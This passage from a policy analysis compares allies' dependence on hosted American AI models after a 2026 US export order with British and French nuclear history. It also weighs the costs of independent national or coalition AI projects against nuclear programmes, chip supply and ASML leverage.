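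If the United States had stopped servicing Trident missiles for the same 19 days, British submarines could have stayed on patrol. Some maintenance would have fallen behind, but the British government would have had time to negotiate before it lost any ability to fire the missiles. By contrast, British users of Fable 5 had already lost access to the model when the G7 leaders met.

Hosted access can also be restored faster than a weapon can be supplied. Fable 5 was available again a day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, while about five and a half years passed between the US offer of Polaris missiles and the first British patrol. Frequent short interruptions would hurt an AI user much more than the owner of a missile.

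The June order did less damage than a complete cut-off would have, because customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8 or use another company's model. A hospital that did so would have lost only what Fable 5 did better. But if using a hosted model counts as an export, the same argument could apply to older models and to every American developer. An ally should not assume that the next order would leave it as many alternatives.

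### Do good relations protect an ally?

One reading of the June order is that it hurt allies by accident, so closer ties with Washington would not have helped them. Reports that officials really wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone support this reading, as does Britain's failure to get an exemption despite its close alliance with the United States and its work on the model's safeguards. The McMahon Act had also hurt Britain largely by accident. Mishcon de Reya concludes that an American political dispute is enough to cut Britain off, even without any hostility towards it.

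A more hopeful reading is that supply returned quickly because the United States gains from it too. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government also had to protect its AI export programme, which offered selected companies faster licence reviews (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The programme would fail if President Macron was right that nobody would buy American AI that Washington might cut off.

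British nuclear history only partly supports this optimism. Kennedy replaced Skybolt within weeks, but Britain waited 12 years after the McMahon Act for American weapon designs, and by then it had developed its own hydrogen bomb. Neither interruption appears to have been aimed at allies, so an ally cannot judge how long an interruption will last from the supplier's lack of hostility. The form of the decision may matter more, since a Commerce Secretary can quickly withdraw his own letter, whereas Eisenhower needed Congress to change the law.

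The two readings are compatible. Allies could have lost access by accident and regained it because the ban hurt Americans. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the restrictions. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so American companies lost Fable 5 too. Foreign users therefore had some protection, because Washington could not cut them off without also cutting off Americans.

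This protection may not last. If developers learn to check nationality, or sell their best models only to approved organisations, a ban on foreign users will disrupt American users much less. This already happened with Mythos 5 in late June, when approved American organisations regained access while foreign ones had to wait. The hopeful reading therefore fits ordinary commercial models better than the most restricted ones, where the government can more easily treat Americans and foreigners differently.

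### What would make a promise credible

A treaty would be firmer than the memorandums and declarations that allies have signed so far. If the Senate had to approve it, Congress could not break the promise unknowingly, as it did in 1946. But Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and governments usually reserve the right to act for national security, the reason given for the June order. A supply treaty would be most useful if it limited how the United States could use that right, for example by requiring several weeks' notice or by letting hospitals and other essential services keep their access while the governments negotiated.

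Congress could also exempt named allies from the export rules. It passed a law allowing such exemptions for defence goods, and in 2024 the United States dropped its licence requirement for many sales to Britain and Australia. The government kept a list of excluded technologies, and it might well put the most capable AI models on a similar list.

An ordinary contract would give less protection. Mishcon de Reya notes that most AI providers' contracts let them suspend service to comply with regulations, so customers may have no remedy when a government orders the suspension.

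An ally that held the weights locally, and had the computers and staff to run them, would have kept its service running on 12 June. The law on weights is also simpler. Washington has a strong claim to control their export, so it could block a transfer more confidently than it can block remote use. Once the ally had a copy, a new American order could not switch the model off, though it could stop updates or make further use illegal under American law.

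Such a transfer is less restricted now than under the January 2025 chip rule, because the Trump administration formally removed that rule's control on model weights in November, according to Holland & Knight. An American developer could now perhaps place a model in an allied government's data centre without a licence, but the Commerce Department could still intervene with another "is informed" letter.

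Developers have their own reasons to refuse to give governments a copy of a model. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with filters, monitors it for use in attacks and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A government running the model itself would have to operate similar protections and accept updates to them, or Anthropic would have to trust it to use the model without them. A copy could also be stolen. Developers might agree to supply an older model with little potential for cyberattacks, which would be enough for much public administration, but they would be most reluctant to hand over a model like Mythos 5.

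Leaving encrypted weights in the allied country and promising to send the key in an emergency would not help much, because the American government could forbid the developer to send it. The ally would need to hold the key from the start, and the supplier would then have to trust the ally almost as much as if the weights were not encrypted.

Stockpiled chips are easier for an ally to arrange, since developers do not have to share any secrets. If hosted access were banned, the ally would need a model to run on the chips, but a downloaded open-weight model would be good enough for many tasks. The economist Clemens Fuest, cited by DW, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5 per cent, so Europe would have to buy much more to serve its own needs. The November rule shows that American law can still apply to chips after their sale. If an owner broke the rules, Washington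 could block further sales to it, but the chips it already had would continue to work.

An ally can also discourage a supplier from cutting it off by providing something the supplier needs. The British minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the government wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Britain had something of this kind in 1948, when its uranium ore helped to reopen cooperation with the United States. Britain's expertise in testing AI is valuable, but the events of June and September suggest that Washington does not consider it indispensable.

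The Netherlands has a stronger claim because the most advanced chip factories need ASML's machines. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration soon after its first members. The Dutch could ask for guaranteed access to models in return. The guarantee would be more credible if breaking it put American supplies at risk, but the Netherlands would have to be willing to retaliate at some cost to ASML.

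Even then, retaliation would take time to work. Chip factories already have their Dutch machines and probably some spare parts, so halting deliveries and servicing might take weeks or months to reduce production, while an American company can end hosted access in an evening. An ally that wants to use this kind of leverage therefore needs enough chips and a stored model to keep essential services running until Washington feels the effect.

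## What an independent system costs and how good it must be

An ally that wants its own AI system has to decide how good the system must be before it can estimate the price. A few racks of chips can keep a stored model running for a tax office, while matching the best American developer might take hundreds of billions of dollars. France faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It could never afford an arsenal as large as the Soviet Union's, so its strategists asked how small a force could still deter an attack.

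### Gallois's argument for a small force

Pierre Gallois, a French air force officer who had worked at NATO's military headquarters, gave the best-known answer to how good an independent nuclear force must be. He argued that a weak state can deter a strong one by threatening damage that outweighs anything the strong state could gain by attacking. He explained his ideas to de Gaulle in April 1956 and published them in a book in 1960.

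Suppose that Soviet leaders would sacrifice at most ten of their own cities to control France. France has 36 bombers in its front-line squadrons. If a third of them get through and each destroys one city, the Soviet Union loses twelve cities, more than its leaders would accept. Doubling the Soviet arsenal would not change this unless the extra weapons stopped French bombers. Gallois used similar numbers. He said that even on the most pessimistic assumptions France could destroy ten Russian cities, and that France was not worth ten cities to the Russians.

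The Soviet leaders would also have to believe that France would retaliate. The threat should therefore deter them if:

chance that France retaliates × cities it would destroy > cities the attacker would give up to control France

With twelve cities on one side and ten on the other, the chance must exceed 83 per cent. Gallois thought a democracy could make such a threat believable only when its own survival was at stake.

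### McNamara's objection and the first French bombers

McNamara (1962), a speech at the University of Michigan titled *The No-Cities Doctrine*, dismissed small national nuclear forces as expensive, soon obsolete and not credible. It argued that a major power could find ways to counter a small force, especially if its bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and might strike first to destroy it. Using the force against cities would amount to suicide, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. If McNamara was right, both numbers on the left side of Gallois's condition were lower than the French supposed.

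The first French bombers largely support McNamara's view. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate in *Unfit for purpose* that the Mirage IV could not reach Moscow even with American tankers. After refuelling, it would still have had about 1,350 miles to fly, with fuel for 860 at most. Within a year of the bomber entering service, its crews had to plan to fly low to avoid Soviet missiles, which halved its range. The American columnist Joseph Alsop estimated that only one bomber would get through to its target, which in the example above would mean losing one city for a prize worth ten.

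French officials knew about these weaknesses. In 1959 the air force chief of staff estimated that 40 long-range bombers would be enough if France joined an American and British attack, but that France would need at least 316 to attack alone. Gallois himself worked for Dassault, the company that built the Mirage IV. In 1963, a year before the first French force entered service, he privately told an American intelligence source that it was already obsolete.

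De Gaulle kept changing his idea of how much destructive power was enough. In 1962 and early 1963 he spoke of being able to kill a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were Frenchmen, which meant roughly 30 to 60 million people. By Pelopidas and Philippe's figures, a French bomb on a large Soviet city would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people. If all 36 bombers had reached different cities, they would have killed fewer than 5 million.

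Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the French force was not a credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine let France keep one at sea at all times. Submarines answered McNamara's objection much better than more bombers would have, because an enemy could not easily destroy them in a first strike. The records that Pelopidas and Philippe found suggest that Soviet officials saw the early French force mainly as a bargaining chip within NATO. This counts against the reply Gallois's defenders could make, that even a small chance of losing Moscow or Leningrad would make a Soviet leader hesitate. Gallois was right that France did not need to match the Soviet Union, though it took France 14 years from its first test to build a force that fitted his argument.

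### Uses of AI with a fixed standard

Gallois's condition sets a fixed standard, since France needed enough bombs to destroy a certain number of cities, regardless of how many the Soviet Union had. Many uses of AI, such as sorting letters for a tax office or summarising hospital records, also have a fixed standard.

For these uses a government mostly needs chips to run a model. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advises Britain to have enough computing capacity on its own soil to run critical AI services, rather than try to build as many data centres as the United States or China. Any spare capacity would go to start-ups, universities and joint work with other middle powers.

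Some apparently routine work is harder to classify. Banks could use an older model to look for money laundering, but criminals change their methods in response, and some will use AI to do it. An accountant with year-old software can still do the accounts correctly but may lose clients to a foreign firm that does them faster. Governments can probably manage with an older model for more of their work than private firms can, because a tax office has no competitors.

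### Contests, and how far open-weight models lag

In a contest such as cyber defence, a defender needs to match the best model that a likely attacker can get, which need not be the best in the world. A hospital that faces ordinary criminals may be reasonably safe with the strongest open-weight model, since the criminals will often be using the same one, but a defence ministry has to worry about states that have their own frontier models.

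How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier therefore matters a great deal. Leicht estimates the overall gap at about four months, but it seems to vary with the task. It looks small for finding individual software flaws, if Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 are right. It looks larger for carrying out a complete attack, since the first two models to finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, were both closed. So anyone planning a country's cyber defence around open-weight models should look at tests of complete attacks as well as the overall gap.

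A lag may do more harm in AI research than in any other contest. Leicht argues that a follower will never have good enough coding agents to keep up, because the leader uses its better ones to widen the gap. Suppose the leader's agents let it do 18 months' work in a year, while a follower's let it do 15. A four-month gap would grow to seven months within the year. But a follower can copy published methods or hire the leader's staff, so the gap need not grow in practice.

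Gallois's argument therefore applies to public services but not to AI research. It applies to cyber defence only where the likely attackers lack frontier models.

### What the British and French nuclear forces cost

Governments hid much of what they spent on nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about the totals. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on atomic work without telling Parliament. This was less than 0.2 per cent of Britain's national income over those years. The money paid for reactors, factories and most of the work on the first bomb, but not for hydrogen bombs, missiles or submarines.

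The civil side became expensive too. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey 2023) shows that in 1962 the Atomic Energy Authority spent £50 million on civil research, a third of the British state's spending on civil research. The Authority had more than 41,000 employees. Scientists who worked on reactors could not work on anything else, so the budget understates what Britain gave up.

France's costs are better documented, partly because the CIA wanted to know whether the expense would stop the programme. In *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a declassified study for the agency's analysts, Smith added up figures from French budgets, parliamentary papers and press reports. He found that nuclear spending, civil and military, rose from 0.6 per cent of gross national product (GNP) in 1960 to an estimated 1.3 per cent in 1965. GNP is close to GDP but also counts residents' income from abroad.

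Smith attributes about two-thirds of the spending up to 1964 to weapons. He estimates the military part at 9.8 to 10.8 billion francs for 1960 to 1964, or 0.55 to 0.6 per cent of France's GNP. He appears to leave out the bombers and missiles, so the whole force cost more. He judges that the French economy could easily bear the programme.

France also paid extra for starting late and working alone. The official estimate for the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was just over $1 billion, and unofficial estimates were about $1.2 billion. Smith calculates that this was 25 to 50 per cent more than the United States had spent on similar plants in the late 1940s, after allowing for inflation. The Americans had already solved the technical problems but did not share the solutions.

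Estimates of how much the force took from the rest of the French defence budget vary widely:

- Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister, said in 1963 that it took less than 13 per cent and would not exceed 25 per cent by 1970.
- The CIA's *The French Nuclear Strike Force Program* (1963) suspected that the real cost might be twice what Messmer said.
- Chemins de mémoire (2020), a French government history site, gives 50 per cent for the 1960s, 40 per cent for the 1970s and a third for the 1980s.

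Messmer put all military spending at 5.5 per cent of GNP, so his 13 per cent would be 0.7 per cent of GNP and the site's 50 per cent would be nearly 2.8 per cent. The 50 per cent may be a share of equipment spending alone, which would explain much of the difference. Messmer, as an official under de Gaulle, also had good reason to make the force look cheap.

France's nuclear deterrent takes a smaller share of GDP than it did during the Cold War. Its budget peaked in 1990 at more than 1 per cent of GDP, according to an Assemblée nationale document. *Le coût caché de la dissuasion nucléaire* (Lavrilleux, 2023) reports that the government plans to spend 13 per cent of the armed forces' budget on the nuclear arsenal from 2024 to 2030, but suggests that the true figure is higher. France's planned defence budget for those years is €413 billion, so 13 per cent would be about €54 billion, or roughly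 0.25 per cent of GDP a year.

In 2006 the British government put the running costs of its nuclear force at 5 to 6 per cent of the defence budget. That excludes new submarines, and in 2015 the government set aside £31 billion for four of them, with another £10 billion in reserve. The French 13 per cent covers new equipment as well as upkeep, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure the cost of doing without American missiles. France almost certainly pays more, because it develops its own missiles, while Britain buys missiles whose development the United States has mostly paid for.

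### Leicht's 500 billion dollars

Leicht estimates the cost of a coalition's frontier AI project over four years. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers might be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. The items in his estimate are listed below.

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
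| Payments to voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Power stations and grid improvements | 10 |
| Electricity and other energy running costs | 3 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The items do add up to about $500 billion, but some of the individual figures are questionable. Leicht's four staff costs come to $62.5 billion, slightly less than the $65 billion he gives. He wants about 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year each, which would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, yet he allows $10 billion. He also allows $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or more than $3 million a year each. He explains that the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares, but it seems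 the staff budget could be reduced.

Leicht's $3 billion energy figure looks too low. He expects the data centres to need 5 to 6 gigawatts. At $70 a megawatt-hour, using 5 gigawatts for a year would cost about $3.1 billion, so his figure covers roughly one year at full power.

The second-largest item is $80 billion for what Leicht calls "a package of bribes", because he expects voters to turn against the project as electricity prices rise and AI threatens jobs. The package would include cheaper electricity for industry and direct payments to people whom the project harms. De Gaulle did not need to buy off the public, and the French nuclear programme did not compete with households for electricity on anything like this scale.

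Leicht's chip estimate assumes that the project will have few customers at first and can use most of its computers for research. This is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose. If Washington cut off the coalition's access to American models, hospitals, ministries and companies would all want to use the new one, and the project would need many more chips to serve them. Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the project after it has a working model, but he gives no figure.

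The project would also have to replace its chips. If they lasted four years, as Berg and Ho assume for their American project, the coalition would face a similar bill just as it finished paying the first. McNamara's complaint about obsolescence applies more strongly to this project than it did to France, whose Mirage IV bombers served for decades.

At $500 billion over four years, the project would cost $125 billion a year. All nine nuclear-armed states together spent slightly less, $119 billion, on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ICAN France (2026), the French branch of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. However, Leicht's coalition would be much richer than France was. The European Union, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion, so the project would take about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year.

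| Programme | Share of national income a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| British atomic work to 1951 | Under 0.2% | Civil and military work before the first test |
| French weapons programme, 1960–64 | 0.55–0.6% | Military nuclear work, apparently without bombers and missiles |
| French nuclear programme, 1965 | 1.3% | Civil and military work together |
| French deterrent, 1990 | Over 1% | The deterrent's budget |
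| French deterrent, 2024–30 | About 0.25% | 13 per cent of the planned defence budget |
| Leicht's coalition (proposed) | About 0.5% | A frontier project over four years |

As a share of income, Leicht's project would therefore cost its members about what the military nuclear programme cost France in the early 1960s, and slightly more than the Manhattan Project cost the United States at its peak. For France alone, $125 billion a year would be 3 to 4 per cent of GDP, more than it spends on all its armed forces. A frontier model on Leicht's scale needs a coalition, whereas one country could afford the bomb, and sharing the model would bring disputes over control.

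Missing the target would also be worse for the coalition than it was for France. Two weeks after the first French test, the French Foreign Ministry (1960) warned that even a "minor deterrent" would cost hundreds of billions of old francs. It said missiles able to threaten Moscow would cost another 500 billion (about $1 billion at the time) and take eight to ten more years, by which time the superpowers might have moved further ahead. The superpowers did move ahead, but French submarines could still threaten Soviet cities. An AI model that reached the 2026 frontier in 2030 might be useful to hospitals, but it would fail at the contests the coalition built it for.

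### What Europe and Britain are spending

No existing European project has a budget close to Leicht's. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, and Leicht's project would spend that total in about six days.

The European Commission's frontier AI grand challenge offers developers time on public supercomputers to train a large open model. The Commission also announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would have a sixth of the chips that Leicht wants. He complains that the Commission has repeatedly watered down good ideas, including these, until they lost their ambition.

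Cosine, a company founded in 2022, is one of the first beneficiaries of Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme. It plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported in June 2026 that the company had raised only $8 million from investors. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large organisations had signed memorandums, not contracts, to help design the model. Cosine aimed to have it in use by the end of the year.

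Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but its plans look more like an attempt to meet a fixed standard. Customers could run the model on their own machines, disconnected from outside networks, for work such as legal review, health administration and money-laundering checks. Cosine's coding tools also support old programming languages that British banks and defence systems still use and that most AI models handle badly. A company with such customers may not need the best general-purpose model.

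Britain's £500 million programme (about $670 million) would certainly not buy an independent system. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computer cluster, so the programme's whole budget would cover about 16 days of that rent.

A comparison in chip-hours gives a better idea of what Cosine could do. One chip running for an hour is one chip-hour. DeepSeek reported that it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. Cosine will train its model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly similar power. If Cosine had the whole machine to itself, the same training would take:

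2,800,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 514 hours, or 21 days

Leicht's 3 million chips could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in 56 minutes. Over a year they would supply about 550 times as many chip-hours as Isambard-AI. Each chip is also more than twice as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, so together they could do over 1,000 times as much computing.

Isambard-AI could therefore train a model of the kind that led the open-weight field at the start of 2025. Leicht considers such comparisons a misleading guide to the frontier, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments, earlier research and the computing that a developer's own AI agents use. Cosine will need computing time for some of this too, and it shares the machine with other users. But this matters less for a company that can learn from published methods instead of having to discover new ones.

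Kelsey describes two long state programmes, begun in the 1950s, in which Britain tried to lead the world in technology. One built the Concorde airliner and the other developed a British design of nuclear power station. The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that they had lost the equivalent of about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Engineers who favoured the programmes dominated the advice ministers received, and nationalised industries could not easily refuse to buy British inventions.

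Leicht's project might create similar pressure. He says the coalition may need protectionist measures to get private firms to use its model even when an American one is available. If the coalition's model were worse, every firm would lose business by using it, in addition to funding it through taxes. Cosine's customers have more freedom because their memorandums do not commit them to buy anything. This makes a failure less costly, but it also leaves Cosine without guaranteed income.

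### Uranium, chips and lithography machines

Britain and France could make plutonium without American consent. Britain had a claim to ore from the Belgian Congo, and France mined uranium at home. Both built reactors that used natural uranium as fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons, so neither depended on American enrichment plants. Smith puts the original cost of the first reactor at Marcoule at about $16 million. The plant to extract the plutonium cost more, but a middle-sized state could afford both.

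France was less self-sufficient in the rest of its nuclear force than in plutonium. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, the guidance system in its first land-based missiles relied on American patents and know-how. But the United States could not have stopped France from making plutonium, the essential ingredient, and once France had enough, it could reuse the plutonium in new warheads.

An AI project has no such freedom. To compete at the frontier, it would have to keep buying new chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. An American export order or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and no European factory could replace it. Leicht expects buying chips to be harder than finding money, land or electricity, because Washington already has the legal powers to block the sales and nearly all the chips come through one American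 firm.

Europe's main leverage is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) quotes Dan Howl of BCS, a British professional body for computing, as saying that the Dutch have "the Hormuz strait on AI technology". The political scientist Henry Farrell advises smaller powers to find at least a "medium-sized cudgel" to push back with, and to develop other sources of supply.

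But closing the Strait of Hormuz stops oil shipments at once, while a ban on Dutch machines and servicing might take weeks or months to reduce chip production. A ban would also hit the wrong countries first. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so factories there would have to lose Dutch machines or servicing before Nvidia ran short. If the ban covered factories in South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, it would hurt a country that Leicht hopes might join the coalition. Washington could also retaliate directly, since ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that the company makes in San Diego.

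Leicht's "coercion shield" has one advantage over most such threats, because the United States would only have to keep allowing Nvidia's sales. A government is more likely to give way over a sale that its own leading company supports than over, say, access to a model it considers dangerous. The Dutch machines might therefore discourage a long embargo on chips.

The threat would be much less useful once an embargo had begun. The project would need chips from the same Taiwanese factories that the Dutch ban was meant to slow down, so carrying out the threat would reduce the project's own future supply. McNamara had a similar doubt about small nuclear forces, whose owners would destroy themselves by using them. The coalition would survive a trade war, though with fewer chips.
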